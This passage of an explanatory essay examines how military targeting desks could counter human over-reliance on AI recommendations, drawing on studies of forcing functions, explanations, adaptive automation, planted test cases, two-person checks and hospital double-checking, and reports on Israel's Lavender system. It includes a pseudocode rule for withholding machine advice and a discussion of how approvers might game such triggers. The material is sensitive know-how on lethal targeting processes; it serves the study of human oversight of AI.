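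Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into halves by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the half that enjoys it more, forcing functions raised the share of completely right answers to meals with wrong advice from 2% to 11%. In the other half, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The researchers tested each half separately, so their analysis does not establish that one gained more than the other. Trust and liking fell only in the half that enjoys effortful thinking more. The researchers suggest that people who enjoy it less might both need and accept stricter forcing functions.

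### Making the machine's mistakes easier to see

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain from it. They see over-reliance as partly a reasonable choice when checking takes as much effort as doing the task alone, and give food tasks like those of Buçinca and colleagues as an example. Better explanations reduce the effort of thinking, rather than making it harder to avoid as forcing functions do.

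They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking whether the line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. The second study replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow, and these did no better than a suggestion alone.

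The third study made the mistakes as obvious as possible. In one version the highlighted path stopped at the wall it should not have crossed, and in another the path turned blue after that wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in the blue version, but only 15 people saw it. In the fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, showing the path had more than twice the effect of the larger reward. The last study measured how much money explanations were worth to its 76 participants, who valued them more when they were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

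The result for partial explanations fits this account, because people can quickly check a full explanation of a short path or a spelling mistake. In a maze, the highlighted path contains everything needed to judge the answer, because a route through a wall is wrong whatever else is true. In target identification, a box around two pipes on a truck only shows where the software looked. An approver can check it in a second and still take the pipes for launch tubes. The researchers also made sure every wrong suggestion came with a path that revealed the mistake, but a real system can give a convincing explanation for a wrong label.

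The blue line has another problem. Software that could tell where its path broke the rules would not have recommended that path. A targeting system can approximate the line only by comparing separate sources. For example, it could warn the approver when the database classification is older than the newest image of the site, or when an entry in another system contradicts it. For the school in Minab, such a check might have found the analyst's 2019 log entry, if somebody had connected the two systems. For the truck, each claim in the nomination could link to the relevant second of video, so the approver would not have to search through hours of it. These links resemble the source data that closed the gap between human and machine intelligence in the Israeli experiments, and they carry the same risk of making a wrong nomination more persuasive.

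Easier checking and added friction can also work together. A rule that approvers must open the newest image before accepting a recommendation adds little work if the image is one click away, so they have less reason to dodge it. If the image is in another system behind another login, approvers will mostly tick the box without looking.

In a 2022 post on a statistics blog, a researcher named Jessica suggests using a forced pause as a baseline for judging other designs. Simply interrupting people shows how much they would gain by paying attention, and a more elaborate explanation should have to do better than that. Otherwise designers may credit their new display with an improvement that any interruption would have produced. She adds that the harder cases are probably those in which people already reason deliberately but from mistaken beliefs. An officer relying on the old database entry for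 the Minab school would have been reasoning this way.

### Trained approvers and the thousandth prompt

Most of the people in these experiments were online workers or students with little at stake. The meal experiment paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes. An approver who might kill civilians has far more reason to check, and the effect of the larger reward in the maze study suggests that this matters. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, similarly expects professionals in high-stakes fields to put up with friction that would drive consumers away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. This is his judgment rather than a finding. The same article also describes research in which people reported relying on AI more when they were short of time or unfamiliar with the subject, as approvers often are.

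Expertise may also change how a forcing function works. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong argues that experts who can already assess the machine's advice may find it tedious to wait for it and may start to ignore the forcing function. He also reports that participants in the experiments on partial explanations engaged with the forcing function when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. That would be a serious weakness for targeting, because an approver with a sharp video would use the pause to study it, while one with a blurred still, who most needs to be cautious, would wait for the label.

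De Jong cites a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people did better with a language model's help but became overconfident about their own accuracy, and most sent it only one prompt. Yan's experiment, in which student teachers answered before reading GPT-4's advice, shows that a forcing function can protect people from a language model's fluently written mistakes. But the experiment tested only the answer-first design, and requiring a written reason probably protects people much less when the same model can write it.

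A bigger uncertainty is whether these results hold up with repeated use. Each participant in the meal experiment saw only three wrong recommendations with each design. In the maze study, participants solved 30 test mazes with the AI, or 15 of the largest size, and Kupfer's participants filled two posts. The results cover at most the first few dozen uses of a device, but an approver in a long campaign may use it thousands of times.

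Habituation is the gradual loss of a response to something that keeps recurring, as when computer users learn to click away security warnings without reading them. De Jong expects prompts that ask people to reflect to wear off too, and cites research on warnings in support, but he does not measure this. There is good reason to expect strong habituation in targeting. In the meal experiment, a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, and the forcing functions cut the acceptance of wrong ingredients by 16 percentage points. They therefore prevented about one such error in every 25 meals (1/(0.25 × 0.16) = 25). If the machine errs in only 5% of cases, the same reduction would prevent one error in every 125 cases. The approver will seldom learn which case that was, so nearly all of the 125 prompts will seem like a waste of time.

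Varying the prompts may slow habituation. A 2015 brain-imaging experiment by Anderson and colleagues, cited by de Jong, examined how warnings that keep changing their appearance reduce it. A targeting system could rotate its questions, asking about the age of the newest image in one file and about people nearby in the next. An approver would have to read each question to answer it, although a stock answer might still work for several.

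None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effects persist. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, the maze studies paid participants for about 20, and Kupfer's participants had at most ten minutes for each post. De Jong writes that researchers have mostly evaluated such devices in single sessions, so it is impossible to tell whether the benefits last. He describes several studies of repeated use, including work with logistics experts using an AI planning system, but these studies measured trust and reliance, not whether people could still reason independently. He also suggests that professionals who reflect only when prompted might lose the habit of reflecting unprompted. If so, an approver who moved to a system without prompts would be worse off than one who had never used them.

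A command could look for habituation in its own logs. If approvers wrote 40 different reasons per 100 approvals in the first month and only five in the sixth, or if the median time they spent on a compulsory video fell from a minute to four seconds, the forcing function would probably have stopped working. Stable figures would be weaker evidence that it still worked, since approvers can write varied reasons without examining the target.

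Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest devices only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a command could pick out 100 recommendations that contained half of those errors. Prompting on every recommendation would prevent about eight errors, or one for every 125 prompts. Prompting only on the selected 100 would prevent about four, or one for every 25 prompts, so approvers would have much more reason to take each prompt seriously. The researchers suggest using the AI's uncertainty to help choose the cases, but that would miss errors the machine makes with high confidence, such as those a stale database entry can cause. The selection would therefore also have to use signs that do not depend on the machine's confidence, such as the age of the record or the number of people living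 nearby.

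## Adaptive automation and inserted test targets

A system can decide when to interrupt an approver based on the file, such as the age of a record, or on the approver's own behaviour, which is the idea behind adaptive automation. On a targeting desk, the software could show recommendations for most of a shift and withhold them for a while once the approver begins to accept everything. To detect this, a command needs cases with known answers. Airports already get such cases by projecting false bombs into X-ray images of real luggage.

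### The control loop

An adaptive system measures something, compares the result with a limit, changes who does which task, and later changes back.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list the possible triggers for adaptive automation. The simplest is a critical event. For example, an aircraft's defences might all switch on when an enemy weapon suddenly appears. But designers have to foresee the event, and it doesn't show how the operator is coping. Other systems measure the operator's errors, or physical signals such as heart rate and pupil size. A system can also use a model to predict when the work will become too much, or combine several of these methods.

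*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal of adaptive automation as keeping people's workload within a proper range, and warns that too little work can be as disastrous as too much.

The designer then decides which tasks to hand over to software. For the truck beside the warehouse, software could fetch the video, translate the intercepts, draw the map, label the truck or estimate casualties. Only the last two replace the approver's own judgment. The designer also decides when the approver takes the task back, which could be after a fixed time, after a number of files, or when the measurement recovers. Setting the limits for starting and stopping help far enough apart prevents constant switching. If help starts at ten waiting files and stops at nine, it will switch on and off all day, so it might stop at four instead.

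### A rule for a targeting desk

The rule below withholds recommendations for 15 files after the approver has agreed with the machine 40 times in a row or has accepted a planted false target.

```
start: streak = 0, missed_test = no, unaided_left = 0

after each decision:
    if the file was a test case:
        cancel any approval and tell the approver
        if the approver accepted it: missed_test = yes
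    else if unaided_left = 0:
        if the approver agreed with the machine: streak = streak + 1
        else: streak = 0
    if unaided_left > 0: unaided_left = unaided_left - 1

before the next file:
    if unaided_left = 0 and (streak >= 40 or missed_test = yes):
        if fewer than 5 files are waiting and none is urgent:
            announce the change
            unaided_left = 15, streak = 0, missed_test = no
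        else: ask the supervisor for a relief approver
    show the recommendation only if unaided_left = 0
```

Careful people also agree with a good machine, so the limit of 40 agreements in a row must be long enough to distinguish them from people who approve everything. The more careful approver in the earlier example of 200 recommendations agreed with the machine 90% of the time. By chance, this person will agree 20 times in a row about once every 72 files, and 40 times in a row about once every 670. Someone who approves everything reaches the limit every 40 files, so it separates the two fairly well. However, a streak is weaker evidence about the person when the machine is better. If the machine improves until it errs in only 2% of cases, the careful approver will agree 96% of the time and set off the rule about once every 100 files.

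A missed test case is a better trigger because it does not depend on the machine's accuracy. If 3% of files are tests, the careful approver, who accepts one wrong target in five, will miss a test about once in 170 files, while someone who accepts everything will miss one about every 33 files. These figures assume that the tests are as hard to spot as real wrong nominations.

### Ten minutes of manual work

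The main evidence for giving work back to operators comes from Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine readings. They also had to notice when the software failed.

In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring badly did so. A control group left the task to the software throughout. All the groups noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, the first two groups caught significantly more failures for the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment.

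*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance (2014)* offers the explanation that automating a task turns it into a monitoring task, and that people are poor at monitoring for long. An approver who no longer has to identify trucks still has to check the software's identifications.

The group that took the task back on a fixed schedule also improved. A command might therefore get much of the benefit without measuring anyone, by scheduling a period without recommendations in every shift. A schedule is also easier to explain to approvers and harder to get around.

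Later work supports the general idea but adds little on errors. In *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems*, Avril, Navarro and colleagues (2020) had 80 students monitor an automated task for 90 minutes at one of four levels of reliability. Some students had two manual sessions in between, which affected how long they looked at the automated task. Students also looked longer at software that was always wrong than at software that was always right. This fits earlier evidence that people make more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems.

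People in the 1996 experiment noticed more after a short spell of manual work, but this does not show that they would keep the skill of telling a launcher from a tanker after a year of reading labels. In *Dynamic decision aiding*, a study of air traffic control, Hilburn calls the evidence on keeping manual skills preliminary and notes that it comes mostly from control and monitoring tasks.

An approver who wants to keep or recover the skill probably has to do the whole task, including opening the raw video and counting the people nearby, and then learn the right answer. Judging fifteen files unaided, with no feedback, would give approvers practice but wouldn't show them their mistakes. A command could check for skill loss by giving approvers the same kind of solved cases, without labels, when they arrive and again every few months. If their d′ falls while their aided decisions look as good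 as ever, the machine's recommendations are making up for the lost skill.

### Relieving a busy operator

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested the opposite use of adaptive automation, in which software takes work away from someone who has too much. Their 16 participants, aged 18 to 28, supervised a drone and a ground robot in 12 simulated reconnaissance missions of five minutes each. They had six seconds to identify each of 20 targets, rerouted the robot when it met an obstacle, answered radio calls, and tried to notice when an icon on the map moved.

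In some missions, participants did everything by hand. In others, target recognition software took over the identification halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes up to that point.

| | By hand | Software for everyone | Software only below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed after halfway | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
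| Questions about the situation answered correctly after halfway | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The researchers credit adaptive automation with the 15-point gain in icon changes over giving everyone the software, but the design makes that hard to believe. Almost everyone fell below the threshold, so the software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as in the missions where everyone got it. This made the two conditions nearly identical. The result also stayed the same when the researchers left out the participants who had not triggered the software. Choosing whom to help cannot explain the gap, which may be due to chance or some unreported difference between the missions.

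The gain from automation over manual work is more convincing, but it came from leaving target identification to the software, and that is the judgment an approver is supposed to keep. The researchers scored identification only in the first half of each mission, when participants did it themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have caught a mistake by the software.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, suggest a better division of work. Their participants controlled a changing process while watching a gauge. Software helped with the main task 20, 40 or 60% of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level of automation. The level mostly determined how well people did the main task and understood the situation. The share of time the software helped mostly determined how heavy the work felt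 and how well they watched the gauge.

Low-level automation gave the best performance on the main task. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that there were 30 participants and that the best level was "batch processing", in which the person makes the choices and the computer carries them out. This favors having the computer take over the fetching, translating and map-drawing during a rush, while the approver continues to identify the truck.

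### The same signal with opposite remedies

People who monitored badly were given work back in the 1996 experiment but had work taken away in the 2009 experiment. Both rules make sense, because the first group was disengaged and the second was overloaded.

Suppose the approver accepts a water tanker planted as a test. Withholding the recommendations might restore the approver's attention after three quiet hours, but with 12 files waiting, it would add work for someone already failing to keep up. The system needs a second measurement to tell these cases apart, and queue length is probably enough for a start.

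| | Few files waiting | Many files waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Approver catches test cases | Scheduled unaided spells only | Software takes over clerical work |
| Approver misses test cases | Unaided spell now | Relieve the approver or slow the queue |

A fast campaign will put many people in the bottom right corner, where neither kind of automation is much help. Airports deal with the problem partly by rotating screeners. CASRA (2018), a Zurich research centre for security screening, reports that performance in monitoring tasks often falls within 30 minutes, and that one study of airport screeners found a drop after 10 minutes when workload was high. At the European airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. A targeting cell cannot rotate its approvers if only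 one qualified person is on shift.

### False threats in real luggage

The idea of planting false signals is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 in connection with radar monitors and factory inspectors.

The airport version is called threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without the added image, since the bag could also contain a real threat. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. Screeners also get feedback when they miss an artificial threat.

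People tend to miss things that rarely appear, and real bombs almost never do, so inserting false ones gives screeners more targets to find. The feedback also motivates screeners, and the results measure their performance. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize staff for their scores.

Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners over four years. A screener's score became reasonably reliable after about 100 events, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. Reliability here is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them, and 100 events gave a value of 0.7. The formula the researchers used to predict reliability from the number of events is

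r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

where r₁ is the current reliability and r₂ the reliability with k times as many events. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person, takes about 170 events. Reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390.

The airport planted a threat in about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an approver would need to see about 3,450 files to encounter 100 tests, which is 69 days' work at 50 files a day. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about nine months' work. An approver who misses one test can reasonably be given 15 unaided files, because little is lost if the miss was bad luck. Judging someone's fitness for the post requires many more tests, which would take much longer to collect.

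Airport auditors regularly send people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and screeners who scored higher on the false images were also more likely to catch these items. Buser and colleagues found this in nearly 1,200 covert tests of 474 screeners. An earlier study they cite found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

Screeners sometimes recognize a false threat because it looks false. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images. In almost one image in six, the false threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that these odd angles lowered the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 12.8% to 11.7%.

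### Planting false targets in a weapons queue

A baggage screener must find threats, and the usual score counts only the threats found, so someone who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. For an approver, the more dangerous mistake is accepting something harmless, so a planted file should contain a water tanker with a plausible recommendation to strike it. Some planted files should contain real launchers, so that an approver can't pass every test by rejecting everything. Others could leave a family out of the casualty estimate, to test for errors of omission.

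Fake target files would be much harder to make than a fake image of a bomb in a suitcase. The video, intercepts, map and database entry would all have to agree, and approvers would learn to spot fakes by looking for inconsistencies. Old nominations now known to have been right or wrong would look more natural, if nobody on the desk remembers them.

The larger problem is that the software could fail to reveal that a test target is false. When this happens with a false bomb at an airport, staff search a bag for nothing, but with a false launcher, a missile can hit whatever stands at those coordinates. The fire-control system would therefore have to refuse test files independently, so that an error in the approval software could not release a weapon.

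Tests in the live queue could also change how approvers treat real files. After seeing the system cancel approved tests, an approver may accept a doubtful file because it is "probably a test" and expect the software to cancel the approval. A false file can also leak into other records. If an analyst copied a planted launcher into a database, it could circulate as the false report on the Chinese ship did.

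A separate queue of test cases at the start of a shift avoids most of these problems. Approvers would know they were being tested and would try harder, so the results would show their best performance rather than their usual performance. That seems acceptable in wartime. Planting cases in the live queue makes more sense in exercises, where no weapon can fire.

### How handovers go wrong

The most relevant recent military study of handovers is Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, from a US Army laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four cockpit-like tasks at once in four 10-minute blocks. Software estimated their workload, automated a task when the estimate rose above one limit, and returned the task when the estimate fell below another. The forced version did this without the aviator's consent, while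 in the voluntary version a switch changed color to suggest a handover and the aviator decided whether to make it.

At intervals the screen froze and the aviators answered questions. On questions about what was going on, they scored 0.85 out of 1 with voluntary handovers and 0.70 with forced ones, or 0.82 and 0.57 when a panel also explained the automation's state. Some of that gap arises because one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people remember switches they flipped themselves. Still, not knowing which tasks were automated would cause problems at a targeting desk. During a period without the machine's help, an approver who missed the announcement could take the empty recommendation field to mean that the machine found nothing wrong, so the screen should state that the system is withholding its answer.

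Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers, with forced ones for emergencies. Voluntary handovers work for relieving a busy approver but badly for giving work back, because an approver who trusts the machine too much will decline. The aviators spent less time looking at automated tasks when handovers were voluntary. The researchers count this as well-placed trust, although the automation performed at only about 80 to 85%. In targeting, the same behavior would be a warning sign. A compromise would make the unaided period compulsory but let the approver choose when to start it within the next half hour.

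The researchers also advise against showing the explanatory panel all the time, because they found it raised workload and weakened awareness. Their own averages are more mixed. Self-rated workload was almost the same with and without the panel, at around 60 out of 100, and aviators with the panel scored much higher on questions about what would happen next (0.72 against 0.21 with forced handovers). Removing such a panel from a targeting screen on this evidence would be premature.

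A change of mode can make the approver miss information. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser cite a 2004 study by Durlach in which people noticed 79% of icon movements on a military map, but only 37% when something else, such as a closing window, happened at the same moment. Similarly, an approver could miss a family walking into the frame if a handover rearranges the screen just then. The handover should wait until the approver has closed the current file.

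Waiting is harder when the trigger is a physical signal. Vogl and colleagues describe such signals as noisy and different from person to person. They used a model of task demands instead, because it is not yet feasible to turn the signals into reliable actions. In Hilburn's study, controllers' pupil size under heavy traffic was about the same whether they worked manually or with automation on a fixed schedule, perhaps because it had already reached its maximum. Even a fairly good detector would cause many needless handovers. If approvers are overloaded 10% of the time, and a detector catches 80% of those periods but also goes off in 20% of the others, about 70% of its alarms will be false.

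Approvers will also learn what triggers unaided spells. Under the rule above, someone who dislikes them can reject one nomination in every 39 and never reach a streak of 40. The easiest nomination to reject is one whose rejection nobody will question, and it may well be a correct target. Varying the limit at random, for example between 30 and 50, would make this harder, and asking for a reason with each rejection would make it visible. Using only the test cases as the trigger would remove the incentive, as long as approvers cannot recognize them.

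## Two-person checks

Commands can keep a single approver alert with periods of unaided work and test cases. They can also require a second person, the checker, to verify the decision before it takes effect. Nuclear plants and hospitals used two-person checks long before anyone studied automation bias. But the term covers several procedures, and in some of them the second person signs without making their own judgment.

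### What the checker sees

A two-key rule requires two people to act before anything happens. In a US missile launch center, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one officer to launch a missile alone. The officers check that the order is genuine, but they don't assess the target. A two-key rule at a targeting desk would prevent an accidental or rogue strike on the truck beside the warehouse, but it would not help if both people mistook a water tanker for a rocket launcher.

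In sequential review, the checker opens a file that already contains the approver's answer and confirms or rejects it. This is quick, but the checker can anchor on the approver's answer just as the approver can anchor on the machine's. An approval chain can also look more thorough than it is. The lawyer who reviews the truck asks whether the law permits an attack on a rocket launcher, and relies on the analyst's claim that it is one. The commander relies on both of them, so three people sign the file although only the analyst has identified the truck.

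In independent double assessment, two people examine the same evidence, and each records an answer before seeing the other's. A third person or a program then compares the answers. Of these procedures, only this one reliably produces a second judgment on the same question, and it works fully only if neither person has seen the machine's label.

A two-source rule requires a second piece of evidence, which one analyst can collect alone. Suppose the odds that the truck is a launcher start out even, and an intercepted call and an informant's report are each four times as likely if it is a launcher as if it isn't. If the two sources are independent, they raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the informant only heard about the truck from someone on that call, the report adds nothing, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

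Requiring two people to agree also means rejecting more correct targets. Suppose two approvers each accept 20% of wrong recommendations and 90% of correct ones, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, one approver would accept 20 wrong targets and 810 correct ones. Requiring both to agree would reduce this to 4 wrong and 729 correct. The second approver would therefore reject about five correct targets for each wrong strike prevented, compared with 10 to 18 for the indiscriminate extra step and about 2.5 in the estimate for answering first.

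### When the checker repeats the approver's mistake

Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* is a guide to estimating how often plant staff make mistakes. It gives formulas for the chance that a second person fails when the first has failed, at five levels of dependence between the two failures. In the table, N is the probability that a checker working alone fails. The last column assumes that the approver also fails on 20% of wrong recommendations.

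| Dependence | Probability that the checker fails after the approver has failed | With N = 0.2 | Wrong recommendations that pass both, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.20 | 4 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.31 | 6 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |

As Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out, the five formulas are versions of a single one:

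P(checker fails, given that the approver failed) = a + (1 − a)N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 5% at the low level, about 14% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. One way to read the formula is that the checker repeats the approver's mistake in a share a of cases and judges afresh in the rest. If the two people fail equally often, a equals the correlation φ in the earlier formula for joint errors.

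Dependence matters most when the checker is good. A checker who would miss one error in 100 when working alone misses about 6 in 100 at low dependence and about 50 in 100 at high dependence. Training the checker to miss only one in 1,000 when working alone would barely change either figure.

Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for their percentages and recommended that others revise them when data became available. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from about 20% to 100%.

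Those estimates are fragile. Each rests on only one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed. The same student performed both actions, and one person's errors may be related differently from those of an approver and a checker. Yang and Park also assumed that without dependence a student would fail only once in 1,000 attempts. They didn't use the observed failure rates as the baseline because those already included the effect of earlier mistakes. But students failed one of the steps in a third of trials, and using that rate would cut one of the estimates from 53% to about 30%.

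The formulas also leave out the reasons two people fail together. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, which covers another method for estimating human error, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. If the approver thinks the truck is a launcher because the file says so, a checker who reads the same file will probably think so too, but the checker has no particular reason to repeat an accidental slip such as opening the wrong file.

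Whaley and Kelly think new information breaks this dependence if it is strong enough to change people's understanding and they don't explain it away. A different crew may not be enough, because an organization's culture can give both crews the same mindset. Whaley and Kelly also warn analysts against assuming dependence by default, but the causes they list include misleading feedback, no feedback and time pressure, which approvers often face.

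People can also accept a mistake because a superior made it. A 1983 procedure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives an example in which several people are in a control room during an emergency. The analysts assume that these extra people are equivalent to no more than three licensed operators, because staff are likely to follow the supervisor's line of thought. A captain checking a colonel's identification of a truck may also be reluctant to disagree.

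### Pairs who watch a machine together

Experiments give little support for the expectation that two people will catch more of a machine's errors than one. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. A 2001 follow-up study of aircrews by Mosier and others also found no obvious advantage for teams.

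One likely cause is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe a 2016 experiment that measured it. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. While doing two other tasks, they monitored software that diagnosed 144 reaction chambers in turn. They could check each diagnosis by clicking on two readings. Some worked alone. Others met a partner who did the same monitoring behind a partition, and were told that only the pair's joint result would count.

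People working alone fully checked 112 chambers on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, a pair checked 125 different chambers, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked as diligently as people did alone, and had skipped chambers independently of each other, a pair would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have removed about half the expected gain.

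However, 36 people are too few to show that pairs have no advantage. The average pair left 19 chambers unchecked, compared with 32 for a person alone. It is more worrying that pairs did better mainly in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more than before, and people with partners checked slightly less. The software never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they detected errors.

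Other experiments did measure detection. In a 2013 experiment reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, people who believed they had a partner were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two follow-up experiments, in which participants who expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the partners did no better than one person.

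The same loss would remove most of the benefit of adding a second approver at a targeting desk. If an approver working alone catches 80% of wrong recommendations, a 25% drop would leave each of two approvers catching 60%. If their errors were unrelated, 16 out of 100 wrong recommendations would pass both, compared with 20 for one approver working alone and 4 for two who each caught 80%.

The 2018 experiments also suggest a remedy. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the teams did better than individuals. A command could log each person's answer separately and tell them so in advance. To judge who was right, it would need cases with known answers, which test files could supply.

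Adding still more people may make checks less reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. As Cymek and colleagues summarize one of his calculations, if each added person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15%, teams of two or three beat one person, but larger teams can do worse. Suppose one person catches 90% of errors, and each colleague who joins lowers everybody's rate by 15 percentage points. Two people would then catch 94% between them, four would catch 91%, and five would catch 83%. A long approval chain may have the same problem if everyone in it expects someone else to find the mistake.

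### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals are likely to publish more about their experience with two-person checks than any army. Many require two nurses to verify the patient, drug and dose before giving high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 medicines checked. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small reduction mattered clinically.

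The checking nurse therefore caught about 29% of the errors that would otherwise have reached patients, a low rate for a simple comparison of a label with a prescription. If we assume that a nurse working alone would miss one error in five, the reliability formula gives a degree of dependence of about 64%, above Swain and Guttmann's high level.

One possible explanation is that nurses rarely check independently. In a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues, as summarized by the consultancy Human Reliability, nurses complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90% of the time, but only 1% of the checks were truly independent. In most hospitals, the paperwork looks the same whether a nurse recalculates a dose or hears "that's 5 milligrams, right?" and signs. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the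 reasons nurses skip checks.

This makes the overall evidence hard to interpret. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most studies did not measure whether nurses checked independently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking does not work, which overstates the evidence. Independent checks could be much more effective than the usual kind. For a military, the more useful lesson is that when a rule requires two independent judgments, people can end up just collecting two signatures.

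### A European rule and an Israeli one

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face on a street camera to a photo in a database. The Conversation reports that at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the result. The rule doesn't bind armed forces, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

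The word "separately" makes the European rule closer to independent double assessment than to sequential review. But both people start from the match the software proposed. They also confirm only that two images show the same person, not that the person belongs on the watchlist.

Dwoskin (2024) reports the same gap in Gaza in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation. Israel's Lavender system gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. To find people Lavender had flagged, Israeli soldiers obtained photos of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare the photos with Lavender's database. A soldier told the newspaper that the matches seemed accurate, but that some soldiers worried because nobody had confirmed these people were still active members.

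Israel's rules for corroboration mostly set how much evidence was needed rather than how many people had to check it. According to The Washington Post, analysts who built the military's older list of targets had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve the target. Lavender's predictions required two pieces of human-derived intelligence. Two people familiar with the work said the military cut this to one at the start of the war in October 2023.

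The soldier described poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacking people on Lavender's prediction alone. Another person considered halving the work acceptable in wartime, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work" and that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. That check is nearly worthless as corroboration, since about half of the people the system might wrongly flag would pass it.

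In the truck example, going from two independent sources to one lowers the odds from 16:1 to 4:1. The actual loss depends on how good the sources were, which is not in the newspaper's account, and on whether they were independent of Lavender. Being named in Hamas files could raise a person's Lavender score, so an analyst who then cited the same files as corroboration would have counted that evidence twice.

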